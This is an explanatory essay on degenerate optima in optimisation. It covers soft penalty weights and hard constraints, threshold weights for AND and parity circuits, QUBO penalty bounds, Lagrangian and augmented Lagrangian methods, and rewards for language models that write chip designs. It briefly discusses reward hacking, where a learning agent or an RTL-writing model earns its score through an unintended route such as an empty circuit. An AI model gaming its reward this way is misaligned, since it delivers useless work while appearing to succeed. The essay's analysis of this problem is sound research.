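# Degenerate optima in cost minimisation: required function as a soft term or as a hard constraint

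## How a cost objective comes to prefer the empty design

An optimiser searches candidate designs for the one with the best score. Engineers use optimisers to shrink computer chips, speed up programs, design neural networks and train robots to walk on little energy. The score nearly always includes a cost, and a design that does nothing usually has the lowest cost. A circuit without gates takes up no area, a program that returns at once has the shortest running time, and a robot that stands still draws very little power. Whether the optimiser returns one of these designs depends on how the score accounts for the job the design was supposed to do.

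Cost is the quantity the optimiser minimises, such as area, gate count, energy or running time. Function is the behaviour the design must have, such as addition for an adder. The violation is a number that equals zero when the function is present and grows as more of it is missing. For a circuit, it might be the number of input combinations that give a wrong output. An empty design has little or no cost because it does none of the required work. If it scores best, it is a degenerate optimum, meaning a best-scoring solution that is useless for the purpose behind the score.

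Write C(x) for the cost of a design x and V(x) for its violation. Function can then enter the problem in three ways:

- The designer leaves it out and minimises C(x) alone.
- The designer adds it as a soft term and minimises C(x) + w·V(x), where the weight w sets how much cost one unit of violation is worth.
- The designer imposes it as a hard constraint, minimising C(x) among the designs with V(x) = 0 and rejecting every other design whatever its cost.

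Leaving function out is the same as setting w to zero, which makes the empty design optimal. A hard constraint excludes the empty design, provided that the measurement of V detects its failure. With a soft term, the empty design is optimal only at some weights, which have to be calculated.

Marilyn Strathern phrased Goodhart's law in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of an online textbook on automated chip architecture, applies the law to search loops that exploit quirks of a simulator instead of improving the hardware.

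Researchers who train learning agents call a closely related effect reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes it as discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and adds that the agent is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers wrote it. Some cases come from a flaw in the reward and others from a gap or bug in the environment, though the border between the two is fuzzy. The empty design is near that border. The designer can correct the score by adding a soft term, or use a hard constraint to state a requirement that had been left implicit.

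### What synthesis tools do with a circuit that does nothing

The empty design turns up in everyday engineering. A logic synthesiser translates a circuit description, written in a hardware description language, into a network of gates. *Can Formal Outsmart Synthesis*, a paper on improving synthesis with formal methods, explains that the synthesiser also removes gates the circuit can do without, since fewer gates can mean less die area and lower power consumption.

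Yosys, an open-source synthesiser, does this in a series of small passes. *Optimization passes*, a chapter of YosysHQ's guide to the tool, gives the rules. A cell whose inputs are all constant is replaced by its constant output. An AND gate with a 0 on either input becomes a 0. A flip-flop (a one-bit memory cell) with a constant data input also becomes a constant. A clean-up pass deletes unused cells and wires, and Yosys repeats the main loop until a round changes nothing.

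Tying an eight-bit multiplier's output wires to 0 disconnects all of its gates from the outputs. The last layer is deleted first, because nothing uses its results. The layer behind it is then unused too, and the deletion continues back to the inputs, leaving a constant on each output wire and no logic cells. Google's *XLS Optimizations*, the documentation of a hardware synthesis toolkit, describes the same procedure as an algorithm that lists every operation without users, deletes the listed operations one at a time, and adds to the list any operand whose only user is the operation being deleted.

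Commercial tools behave similarly. In Vivado, AMD's design suite for programmable chips, a default step eliminates logic such as an AND with a constant 0 input, according to AMD's *Constant Propagation (Default)* (2021). AMD's *Sweep (Default)* (2025) describes another default step, which removes unconnected nets and cells that drive nothing.

Engineers sometimes get an empty design by accident. On the forum element14, a user made a design that only set a board's LEDs to the fixed pattern 0100, and Vivado stopped with the message "The design is empty". One reply guessed that the tool had optimised the logic away, and suggested driving the LEDs from a push button or a counter. Another recommended checking the port names, which would also fit the accompanying warnings, and the thread ends without a confirmed diagnosis. In *Total Registers Used = 0*, a user posting as Altera_Forum had a design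 that synthesised normally on its own but disappeared completely once a new top level connected it to the board. A missing connection in that top level would produce this, since a gate counts as used only if its result leaves the chip. Yosys has a pass, listed as opt_hier in YosysHQ's *Optimization passes*, that carries unused and constant signals across module boundaries, so one missing connection at the top can remove the modules below.

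The synthesisers in these cases apply only rewrites that preserve the circuit's behaviour, so a properly connected multiplier stays a multiplier however many passes run. They never trade correct answers for fewer gates, so these cases are not examples of a synthesiser reaching a degenerate optimum. Google's toolkit builds this protection into its deletion test, which never lets the pass delete a function's return value or any operation with a side effect, such as a send, a receive or a register write. Constant folding in the same toolkit uses the toolkit's own interpreter to calculate the replacement value, so the constant matches what the circuit would have computed.

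The guarantee has an exception for bits marked "x", which hardware simulation uses when a bit's value is unknown or irrelevant. If one bit of a is x, the sum a+0 is x in every position, whereas a is x only in that one. Replacing a+0 with a therefore changes the result, and YosysHQ provides an option, -keepdc, that switches off rewrites of this kind. Whether a rewrite preserves function depends on which differences count.

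A more important limit is that the guarantee covers only the description the tool receives. If that description ties the outputs to 0, an empty chip is the correct translation. A search procedure that may propose any circuit, or a language model that rewrites the description, has no such guarantee, so its designer has to include the required function in the score or check for it separately.

### AND and parity, worked by hand

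Suppose an unrestricted search of this kind looks for an n-input AND, the circuit that outputs 1 when all n inputs are 1 and outputs 0 otherwise. It may use any two-input gates at a cost of 1 each, while constants and bare wires are free. A chain of n−1 two-input ANDs computes this function. No cheaper circuit can, because the output depends on all n inputs and each gate combines at most two signals into one.

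The truth table of the circuit lists every combination of inputs with the correct output beside it, 2^n rows in all. Let the score, which the procedure minimises, be

J = gates + w × (share of truth-table rows wrong).

The working circuit has no wrong rows and scores n−1. The constant 0, a circuit that always outputs 0, uses no gates. It is wrong only on the row where all inputs are 1, so its violation is 1/2^n and its score is w/2^n. The working circuit has the lower score only if w exceeds (n−1)·2^n.

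The weight must exceed 4 for two inputs, 1,792 for eight, and about 1.3×10^11 for thirty-two. A designer who tries a weight of 100 or 1,000 on the two-input case will get an AND gate, but on the eight-input case the same weight returns the constant 0, which is 99.6 per cent accurate.

The n-input parity circuit outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. It also takes n−1 gates, in this case exclusive-ORs, but a constant is wrong on half the rows of the truth table and scores w/2. The working circuit scores lower once w exceeds 2(n−1), which is 14 for eight inputs and 62 for thirty-two. At n = 8, the two functions have the same number of gates and inputs but need weights that differ by a factor of 128, purely because a constant matches one of them well and the other badly.

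For these two functions, no half-built circuit that saves a few gates by allowing a few errors does better than both the complete circuit and a constant. The table shows the eight-input case.

| Gates | Candidate for the AND | Its wrong rows (of 256) | Fewest wrong rows possible for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 0 | 1 | 128 |
| 1 | AND of two inputs | 63 | 128 |
| 3 | AND of four inputs | 15 | 128 |
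| 5 | AND of six inputs | 3 | 128 |
| 6 | AND of seven inputs | 1 | 128 |
| 7 | AND of all eight inputs | 0 | 0 |

With the AND, every failing circuit is wrong on at least one row. The constant 0 is wrong on exactly one row and has zero cost, so no failing circuit can score better at any weight. With parity, a circuit of fewer than n−1 gates leaves at least one input unread. Flipping that input changes the correct answer but not the circuit's output, so the circuit is wrong on exactly one row of each pair that differs only in that input. It is therefore wrong on half the table, which makes it no more accurate than a circuit with no gates. Failing circuits with n−1 gates or more cost at least as much as the working one, so they score worse than it at any positive weight.

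Partial circuits do not change the optimum, but they can keep a search from reaching it. At w = 2,000 the eight-input AND scores 7 and the constant 0 scores 7.8, so the weight is large enough to make the working circuit the best design. But a procedure that starts from the constant, adds one gate at a time and accepts only improvements will stay at the constant, because it must first pass through the AND of two inputs, which scores about 493. The same procedure would stay at the complete AND if it started there, since removing a gate raises the score from 7 to 13.8.

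### The threshold weight

The two results are instances of one formula. Let C* be the cost of the cheapest working design. Its violation is zero, so it scores C* at every weight. A failing design x scores C(x) + w·V(x), and the working design beats it when

w > (C* − C(x)) / V(x).

The right-hand side is the cost that x saves divided by its violation, measured in gates saved per unit of failure. The threshold weight is the largest value of this ratio over all failing designs, and the weight has to exceed it. Failing designs that cost more than C* have a negative ratio, so they do not affect the threshold.

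It is usually infeasible to compute the ratio for every failing design, but the threshold is easy to bound. If costs are never negative, no design saves more than C*. Dividing C* by the smallest nonzero violation therefore gives an upper bound on the threshold, and any weight above that bound is safe. For the eight-input AND, the bound is exact because the constant 0 has both the lowest possible cost and the smallest possible violation. For eight-input parity, it is far higher than necessary. Some parity circuits are wrong on a single row, so the bound is again 7 × 256 = 1,792, where 14 would do. Those nearly correct circuits cost at least as much as the correct one, so they can't beat it at any positive weight, but the bound doesn't take their costs into account.

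Most of the recent work on such bounds comes from quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation (QUBO), a problem format with 0/1 variables. Many quantum and quantum-inspired machines accept only this format, which has no place for constraints, so users must turn every constraint into a soft term. *A Quantum Constraint Generation Framework for Binary Linear Programs* (2025) also derives the weight as a cost difference divided by a violation, then bounds it by the sum of all absolute costs divided by the smallest violation. But it starts from a stricter requirement, that every working design, however wasteful, must score better than every failing one. This is more than is needed to make the lowest-cost working design the optimum.

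Broesamle and Nickel (2026), in *Quantum Optimization in Loc(Q)ation Science*, prove a theorem of this type for integer programs. They build the soft terms so that any violation counts as at least 1. A weight above the sum of the absolute costs then guarantees that every best solution of the weighted problem is also a best solution of the constrained one. The bound, which they call tight, can still be loose on a particular problem. For example, if a search for an eight-input AND can switch on any of 100 gate positions, and the violation is the number of wrong truth-table rows, the costs sum to 100. The theorem therefore requires a weight above 100, although the true threshold is 7.

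A single working design is enough to set the penalty weight. In *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers*, Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2026) restate an earlier recipe in which the weight is the cost of any known solution that meets the constraints, minus a lower bound on the cost of all candidates, plus a small margin. A designer who already has an inefficient eight-input AND of twelve gates could set the weight just above 12, since the lower bound on gate count is zero. The known circuit has to work, but it need not be close to optimal.

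Some problems need a weight far below C* because a failing design can be repaired in small steps. One example is finding the cheapest vertex cover of a network, which is a set of nodes that touches every link. The empty design is the empty set, which costs nothing and leaves every link uncovered. *QROSS* (2021) states that any weight above the cost of the most expensive single node is enough in theory. If a set misses a link, adding a node at one end of that link raises the cost by at most the cost of that node and removes at least one violation, so the score falls. A set that leaves a link uncovered therefore can't have the best score, however large the network is or however much a full cover costs. The AND circuit can't be repaired this way. Adding the first gate to the constant 0 increases both the cost and the violation, and the score improves only when the whole circuit is in place.

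Finding the smallest weight that works for an exact solver is NP-hard, as Alessandroni and colleagues report from earlier work, so no known method is fast on every large instance. This is not too surprising, since the formula contains C*, the answer to the original problem. *A Tutorial on Formulating and Using QUBO Models* (2018) warns that a very large weight overwhelms the cost information, so that a solver can hardly tell a good solution from a poor one. It describes a "Goldilocks region" of considerable size between weights that are too small and too large. Li and Zhang (2015), in *Minimum penalty for constrained evolutionary optimization*, recommend a weight slightly above the minimum that they calculate.

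Measurements by Alessandroni and colleagues suggest that the useful range of weights can also be narrow. They ran number-partitioning and route-planning problems on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, a special-purpose machine for QUBO problems, at a range of weights. Over a short interval of increasing weight, the machine went from returning almost only solutions that broke the constraints to returning mostly valid ones. Beyond that interval, the valid solutions had steadily higher objective values, and the useful range shrank as the problems grew. A simple standard formula for the weight gave values between about 10^8 and 10^10, several orders of magnitude above the range where they found the transition.

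Those machines are approximate solvers, which return low-scoring designs more often than high-scoring ones but don't always return the best. For them, exceeding the threshold is not quite enough, even in principle. In the eight-input AND at w = 2,000, the working circuit scores 7 and the constant 0 scores 7.8. A sampler that picks each design with probability proportional to e^(−J), one common model of such solvers, would return the constant 0 about 44 times for every 100 times it returned the working circuit. Alessandroni and colleagues propose choosing the weight from an estimate of the solver's output distribution, so that valid, low-cost solutions appear with at least a chosen probability.

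A finite set of designs has a smallest nonzero violation, so if some design works, a weight above the threshold exists. Above the threshold, an exact solver returns the cheapest working design, as it would under a hard constraint. To set the weight safely, a designer needs an upper bound on C* and a lower bound on the smallest nonzero violation. The designer can avoid needing either bound by adjusting the weight during the run until the violation disappears, as methods with Lagrange multipliers do. Non-convex trade-offs still complicate the use of weights in other ways.

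On an infinite set of designs the threshold may not exist. For example, a design might have one dial t between 0 and 1, with cost t and violation (1−t)^2, so that only t = 1 works. The ratio in the formula is then 1/(1−t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. For any weight w above one half, the best setting is t = 1 − 1/(2w), which always falls short of the requirement. If the violation is 1−t instead, the ratio is 1 at every failing setting, so any weight above 1 gives a working design.

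### How the measure of violation moves the threshold

The dial example shows that whether a sufficient weight exists can depend on how violation is measured. In the circuit examples, a sufficient weight always exists, but how large it must be depends on the measure. The table gives the thresholds for the eight-input circuits under four measures.

| Measure of violation | Threshold for the AND | Threshold for parity |
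|---|---|---|
| Share of rows wrong | 1,792 | 14 |
| Number of rows wrong | 7 | about 0.055 |
| 1 if any row is wrong, otherwise 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted share, with half of all weight on the all-ones row | 510 | about 28 |

Counting the wrong rows instead of measuring their share only changes the units, and dividing the weight by 256 keeps the ranking of designs the same. The change is still useful for the AND because the threshold no longer grows exponentially. It becomes n−1 for n inputs, or 31 for thirty-two. A weight above the gate count of a known working circuit is then enough for any function. It is risky to reuse a weight from one measure with the other, or to reuse a small circuit's weight for a large one when scoring by share.

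A pass-or-fail flag makes the threshold equal to C* for every function that a free constant cannot compute, so the designer doesn't need to know how well a constant imitates the target. However, a circuit with one wrong row scores no better than one of the same size with two hundred, so the search is not rewarded for coming closer. For parity, this makes no difference until the circuit has at least n−1 gates, because all smaller circuits are equally wrong.

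Weighting rows by importance only partly fixes the problem with the AND, whose single decisive row counts for so little. If the all-ones row gets half of the total weight and the other 255 rows share the rest equally, the constant 0 has a violation of one half, and the working circuit beats it at any penalty weight above 14. But the threshold for the complete circuit to be the best design falls only to 510, because an AND of seven inputs saves one gate and is wrong on just one unimportant row. At a penalty weight of 100, the best design is an AND of five inputs, which scores about 5.4 against 7 for the complete circuit. It ignores three of the eight inputs and is wrong on seven rows, yet a designer who checked only for empty circuits would accept it.

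All four measures require checking every row. A circuit with 32 inputs has about 4.3 billion rows, and a random sample of a thousand includes the all-ones row about once in four million attempts. When the sample misses that row, the constant 0 has a measured violation of zero, and neither a weight nor a hard constraint will exclude it. Testbenches that miss faults therefore matter to both methods.

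## Fixed weights and stated constraints compared

In the circuit examples, the weight multiplies a violation, which is zero for every working design. Deep-learning researchers often take a quantity that has a limit, such as the size of a network or its rate of unsafe answers, and add the weighted quantity itself to the score. The score then keeps improving as the quantity falls further below its limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) criticise this practice in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* and recommend constraints instead.

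Write f(x) for the quantity to minimise, g(x) for the quantity with a limit, and ε for the limit. The paper compares two problems:

- The fixed weighted sum is to minimise f(x) + c·g(x), where the designer chooses the weight c before the run.
- The constrained problem is to minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε.

For a chip, f could be the area and g the error rate. In deep learning the roles are often reversed, so that f is the error on the task and g is a cost such as the number of active connections, but the mathematics is the same. For the chip, the violation is the amount by which g(x) exceeds ε, or zero if it doesn't. The weighted sum doesn't include ε.

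Ramirez and colleagues make three objections to using a fixed weight c. In some problems, no value of c leads to the constrained answer. Where a suitable c exists, finding it takes trial and error, and every trial is a full training run. A team can also relax a requirement without anyone noticing, because lowering c looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues apply these objections only to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a weight may describe the problem better when the aim is a preference or a proxy without a clear threshold.

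### A problem that no weight solves

The paper's example is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x lies between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. As x grows, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1, so the solution is the largest x the constraint allows, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, this is π/6, or 30 degrees, where cos x ≈ 0.866.

The weighted version minimises cos x + c·sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative throughout the interior of the interval, so the graph is an arch and its lowest point is at one of the ends. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 gives π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives 0, which has the highest possible cost and uses none of the allowance. At c = 1 the two ends tie. The table shows the scores for ε = 0.5.

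| x | cos x | sin x | Score at c = 0.5 | Score at c = 0.577 | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π/6 (constrained answer) | 0.866 | 0.5 | 1.116 | 1.155 | 1.366 | 1.866 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.577 | 1 | 2 |

The weight 0.577 is the problem's Lagrange multiplier, ε/√(1−ε²), which is the theoretically correct weight. At this weight the slopes of the two terms cancel at the constrained solution, x = π/6. In a convex problem, π/6 would then minimise the weighted objective, but here it gives the highest, and therefore worst, value on the whole interval.

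The endpoint at π/2 corresponds to the empty design, since it costs nothing and fails the requirement. A designer who raised c in small steps would keep getting this useless answer until c passed 1, and would then get one with far more margin than the limit requires.

### Why weights reach only part of the trade-off curve

The failure is easier to see on a graph with f on the horizontal axis and g on the vertical axis. Each x gives one point, and together the points form a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bulges away from the origin. Points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right, and lines nearer the origin have lower scores. Minimising the score means sliding the line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching the curve. On this quarter circle, the last point of contact is always an end, and the weight determines which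 end by setting the slope of the line.

Suppose instead that the curve sags towards the origin between its two ends. Tilting the line then moves its last point of contact smoothly from one end to the other. Many real curves sag in some places and bulge in others. A string pulled tight underneath such a curve would follow the sagging parts and bridge the bulges, tracing what mathematicians call the convex envelope. Minimising a weighted sum can find only designs where the string touches the curve, so it misses every design on a bulge, even one with the lowest possible cost for its limit.

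Ramirez and colleagues adapted the example from a blog post by Degrave and Korshunova (2021), *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* Degrave and Korshunova minimised the same pair of losses with two models that differed only in how the parameters affected the output. On the model with a sagging curve, changing the weight moved the result along the curve. On the model with a bulging curve, all the results gathered in two clusters, in each of which one loss was ignored. They add that with a mixed curve, a slight change of weight can make the result jump from one sagging part to another, and that the starting point also affects where it lands.

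A designer can't easily check for a bulge beforehand. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this would require knowing the curve around the limit, which means having already solved the constrained problem.

The objection is weaker when the requirement is complete correctness. No design has a violation below zero, so the working designs are at the end of the curve, and if the set of designs is finite, minimising with a large enough weight always gives one of them. In the cosine example, the constrained answer at ε = 0 is x = 0, and every weight above 1 gives the same answer. The AND and parity results therefore still hold. The objection applies to limits partway along the curve, such as allowing a circuit to be wrong on two per cent of inputs or requiring a network to shrink to half its size.

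### The cost of finding a weight

The paper's first experiment used a network with two hidden layers, of 300 and 100 units, to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST image set. During training, the network learned gates that could switch off a unit's outgoing connections. Its density is the share of connections that remain active, and the target was at most 50 per cent.

Ramirez and colleagues began with two penalised runs, at weights of 0.001 and 1, which gave densities of 84.5 and 25.3 per cent. They then bisected the range on a logarithmic scale, training the network for 150 epochs (passes through the data) each time. The next five runs gave 68.1, 54.2, 39.0, 46.9 and 50.5 per cent. They stopped there because the last density was within one percentage point of the target, though still slightly over the limit.

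They support the claim that a constrained method needs only one run by citing an earlier study by Gallego-Posada and colleagues, whose bisection experiment they were repeating. In their own timings, a penalised run took a median of 8.17 minutes and a constrained run 8.30, so seven penalised runs would take about 57 minutes.

The experiment measures little besides the effort of tuning. According to the paper, the network with 25.3 per cent density performs worse because of its extra sparsity, but its training accuracy was 99.97 per cent, the same as that of the network with 84.5 per cent density. All seven accuracies were between 99.96 and 100 per cent.

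The other experiment has a clearer penalty for overshooting. A linear classifier separates 400 points in the plane into two classes of equal size, subject to the requirement that the average predicted probability of class 0 be at least 70 per cent. Without the requirement, the average is about 50 per cent and the accuracy is 99.75 per cent. Raising the average to 70 per cent forces some mistakes, so the best solution meets the requirement without exceeding it.

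The penalised and constrained runs used the same 20 numbers, zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100. Each number was the fixed weight in a penalised run and, in a constrained run, the step size with which the Lagrangian method, described below, adjusts its weight. The table gives six of the 20.

| Number tried | Fixed weight: average probability (%) | Fixed weight: accuracy (%) | Lagrangian: average probability (%) | Lagrangian: accuracy (%) |
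|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.96 | 99.75 | 59.56 | 96.25 |
| 0.01 | 49.98 | 99.75 | 69.96 | 84.25 |
| 1 | 54.24 | 99.50 | 70.00 | 84.25 |
| 2.15 | 74.98 | 74.00 | 70.00 | 84.25 |
| 4.6 | 88.89 | 50.25 | 70.00 | 84.25 |
| 100 | 99.50 | 50.00 | 70.00 | 84.25 |

No fixed weight matched the target. The Lagrangian method came within a tenth of a point of it at 15 of the 20 step sizes. It missed at the five smallest because the weight grew too slowly for the 10,000 training steps. With the closest fixed weight, 2.15, the classifier met the requirement but was ten points less accurate than with the constraint.

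This is good evidence that step sizes are easier to choose than weights, but it doesn't show that no suitable weight exists. In the successful Lagrangian runs the weight settled at about 1.83, between the adjacent grid values 1 and 2.15, and the authors concede that a finer sweep may well find a fixed weight that works. A designer who had seen the results at those two values would look between them next. The handful of extra runs this takes would matter little for a five-second experiment but a great deal for a network that takes weeks to train.

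A suitable weight can be awkward to find. The weight converts units of g into units of f, and there is seldom a natural conversion rate to start from. Its effect is often nonlinear, as the table shows between 1 and 4.6. A weight that suits one network may fail on another, and with several requirements the designer has to choose all the weights together. The limit ε, by contrast, is in the units of the requirement, so an engineer who needs a model to fit in a given amount of memory can use that amount as the limit.

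The paper's remaining objection to fixed weights is about accountability, and it isn't backed by an experiment. A classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap can end up with a small one in exchange for accuracy, and readers won't see it if the report gives only the accuracy. With a stated limit, readers can check whether the model meets it, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. This seems right, but the protection comes from stating the limit and checking the final design against it, which a team can also do after a weighted search. A team that adopts a constraint can still quietly choose an easier test.

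### How the Lagrangian method adjusts the weight

The Lagrangian method keeps the weighted sum and lets the weight change during the run. It works with the expression

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ·(g(x) − ε),

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier and may not be negative. The aim is to find the x that minimises L when λ takes its worst possible value for that x. If g(x) exceeds ε, a larger λ makes L as large as one likes, so no inadmissible x can win. If g(x) is within the limit, the worst λ leaves only f(x). The min-max problem therefore has the same answer as the constrained one. The usual procedure starts with λ = 0 and repeats these steps:

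1. Measure g(x) at the current x and subtract ε.
2. Multiply the difference by a step size η and add the result to λ. If λ is now negative, reset it to zero.
3. Move x a small step downhill on f(x) + λ·g(x), treating λ as fixed.

While the design exceeds the limit, λ rises and the search gives more weight to reducing g. Once the design is below the limit, λ falls and the search shifts back toward reducing f. A fixed weight is the special case η = 0. Each round adds only a few arithmetic operations per constraint, which is why the timings above differ little.

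In their 1987 conference paper *Constrained Differential Optimization*, Platt and Barr proposed this scheme for neural networks, building on older work in numerical analysis. They explain that λ has to move uphill while x moves downhill because, for any fixed x that misses the target, one could lower L without limit by sending λ to plus or minus infinity. A search that went downhill in both variables would therefore diverge from the answer.

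The procedure tends to overshoot because λ accumulates past violations. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, suppose x starts at 0.5 and λ at 0, with the paper's step sizes of 0.01 for x and 0.3 for λ. Since sin 0.5 is 0.479, the design is within the limit, so λ stays at zero and x rises slowly. After five steps x has just passed π/6, and the violation of about 0.0007 adds only 0.0002 to λ. But λ must exceed 0.577 before x turns back, and by then x is well past the limit. Ramirez and colleagues report that the undamped method never settles at the answer to this problem. Depending on ε, it either oscillates around the answer or stops at one end of the interval.

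The remedy is damping, which adds a second change to the multiplier λ at each step, equal to a coefficient κ times the change in g since the previous step. The paper's setting for the cosine example corresponds to κ = 12. When sin x rises by 0.004 in one step, this term raises λ by about 0.05 even if x is still within the limit, so the correction starts before the constraint is violated. When g is falling, the same term holds λ back and prevents an overshoot in the other direction. With damping, x reached arcsin ε within 1,000 steps at every limit tested, in runs that all started from x = 0.5.

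Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, explain why this kind of damping works by proving it equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, an older technique that adds a penalty on the squared violation to L. The two methods produce the same sequence of x values for constraints of the form h(x) = 0, and converge to the same set of points for limits such as g(x) ≤ ε. The equivalence requires one gradient step in x for each change of the multiplier. For several steps, or for methods that use second derivatives, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian.

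In the cosine example, the second derivative of L at the constrained answer and the correct multiplier is −1/cos x, so L has a local maximum in x there. Adding a damping penalty of (κ/2)·(sin x − ε)² increases the second derivative by κ·cos²x. The maximum therefore becomes a local minimum once κ exceeds 1/cos³x, which is about 1.5 for ε = 0.5 and 4.6 for ε = 0.8.

The constrained method also has a coefficient, κ, with a threshold that nobody knows in advance, but κ is easier to set than the fixed weight c in the sum f + c·g. Any κ above the threshold lets the search settle on the constrained answer, and the size of κ doesn't change that answer. Larger values dampen oscillations more but can make the problem numerically awkward, according to Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien. On a decoding task, Platt and Barr found that any damping strength from 0.02 to 2.0 stopped the oscillations, and that 0.2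 was enough for both a 5×5 and a 20×20 version.

### When a fixed weight is enough

A fixed weight works well on convex problems, where f and g both curve upwards and the trade-off curve has no bulges. Ramirez and colleagues prove that if the weight equals the Lagrange multiplier, the constrained answer also minimises the weighted sum. Platt and Barr introduce multipliers with a simple problem of this type, finding the point on the line x + y = 1 closest to the origin. Minimising x² + y² − (x + y) without the constraint gives the correct point, (½, ½). But the weight of −1 comes from solving the constrained problem, and any other weight gives a point off the line.

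Applying the weight only to the violation removes much of this difficulty, because too large a weight no longer pushes the design beyond the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism and call them principled methods of constrained optimisation. How well these penalties work depends on their shape near the limit.

In the earlier design with a single dial, any weight above 1 eliminated the shortfall when the violation was measured as 1−t, but no weight fully eliminated it when the violation was measured as (1−t)². Nocedal and Wright (2006), in the chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* of *Numerical Optimization*, call a penalty exact if a single minimisation at a finite weight can give the constrained answer, as it does with 1−t.

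A quadratic penalty is generally not exact. Squaring a very small shortfall makes it much smaller, so at any finite weight, a small enough shortfall lowers the cost by more than the penalty it adds.

Nocedal and Wright show that this applies to smooth penalties in general. A smooth penalty that is zero at the limit and positive elsewhere has zero slope at the limit, so it can't counteract the slope of the cost there. Only a penalty with a kink can be exact. The kink causes difficulty for gradient-based methods, which is one reason quadratic penalties are popular despite the small violation they leave. The usual practice is to raise the weight in stages and start each search from the previous result. At large weights, the score is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which slows many standard methods. The augmented Lagrangian uses a multiplier to supply the missing slope, so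 it doesn't need enormous weights.

The textbook also states that a kinked penalty is exact near a solution if its weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier and the solution meets standard regularity conditions. A non-convex problem may need a larger weight for the solution to have a lower penalised cost than distant designs as well.

The multiplier and the threshold weight can be far apart, as the cosine example shows. With ε = 0.5, the new score is cos x + w·max(0, sin x − 0.5). The constrained answer π/6 has no violation and scores 0.866 at every weight, while π/2 scores w/2. For any w above the multiplier, 0.577, π/6 is a local minimum. It becomes the best point on the interval only when w exceeds the threshold weight, √3 (about 1.73). Minimising the new score with a fixed weight of 2 therefore gives the constrained answer, which no weight c in cos x + c·sin x can do. The earlier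 score failed because it applied the weight to g instead of to the violation.

This is the best case for the weighted form, but it assumes that the optimiser finds the global minimum. At w = 2, a search that moves only downhill and starts beyond x ≈ 1.11 will end at π/2, because cos x falls faster than the penalty grows in that region. A larger weight narrows the region but doesn't remove it.

### What constraints cost

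The constrained search can also get stuck at π/2. The slope of sin x is zero there, so no multiplier, however large, gives the search a direction to move in. Nocedal and Wright describe such places as infeasible stationary points, where the design breaks the requirement but the violation has no downward slope in any direction. A step to the left would reduce the violation, but a method that uses only the slope can't detect this. A hard constraint rules out accepting such a design, but the search still needs a way to leave it.

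The problem is worse when the test only accepts or rejects, as with the pass-or-fail flag for circuits, because a candidate that nearly passes scores no better than one that is far off. The Lagrangian method needs a graded measure of function so that it has a shortfall to reduce, even though the final requirement is pass or fail.

Some constrained methods also need a working design from the start. The lecture slides *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2009) list this requirement for active-set and interior-point methods, two standard families of solver, and note that penalty methods don't have it. An Oxford lecture, *Penalty methods and augmented Lagrangian methods for nonlinear programming*, adds that satisfying general equality constraints at every step is very hard and sometimes impossible. An engineer who wants to shrink an existing multiplier can start from that multiplier, but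 a search that builds a circuit from nothing has no working design to start from.

One way to get a starting point is to satisfy the constraint first, then reduce the cost, returning to the constraint whenever the design breaks it. In a follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova report that this works on both sagging and bulging curves. But the method considers only one of the two quantities at a time, so the easiest way to satisfy the constraint may lead to a region where the cost barely responds to small changes, and each repair can undo the previous cost reduction. It is also poorly suited to training on random samples of the data, because a sample can violate a limit that the full data set meets.

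Sampling also causes trouble for the Lagrangian method. If each step estimates g from a small batch, the estimates are noisy and λ fluctuates instead of settling. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that current constrained methods may oscillate or diverge, and that the remedies add settings of their own. They see this as a reason to improve the methods, because the weighted sum is just as noisy and non-convex and only shifts the difficulty to choosing c. They also grant that a moderately tuned weight is often an adequate baseline when an acceptable trade-off is enough.

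A designer may also impose impossible constraints. Platt and Barr give the example of requiring both x = 0 and x = 1. Their method settles on a compromise between the two while the multipliers grow towards infinity. A multiplier that never stops rising is often a sign that no design can meet its constraint, whereas a fixed weight produces the compromise without that sign.

Finally, a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge this counterargument and reply that requirements enforced with penalties need not generalise any better. Their experiments do not settle the question, because a network's density is the same on any data, and the 70 per cent average, which does depend on the data, is reported only for the 400 points used to train the classifier.

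## Chip designs written by language models: rewards for area, delay and power

If a language model writing a circuit description leaves out part of the required function, the circuit usually gets smaller. Several research groups now train or steer such models on area, delay and power as well as correctness, so they have to decide how the reward should combine correctness with the other three.

The model reads a specification in plain English and writes a register-transfer level (RTL) description, usually in Verilog, of what a circuit stores and how the data change on each clock cycle. A compiler checks the syntax, and a simulator runs the circuit against a testbench, a program that supplies inputs and checks the outputs. Yosys or a similar synthesiser then builds the circuit from a library of standard cells, which gives its area. Other tools estimate its power and its delay, the time a signal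 needs to travel the slowest path. Many papers multiply the three figures into a PPA product (power × delay × area), so halving all three reduces the product to an eighth.

An empty design can compile without errors. Of these steps, only simulation compares the design's outputs with the required ones, so the reward has to use the simulation result.

### Checking function before cost

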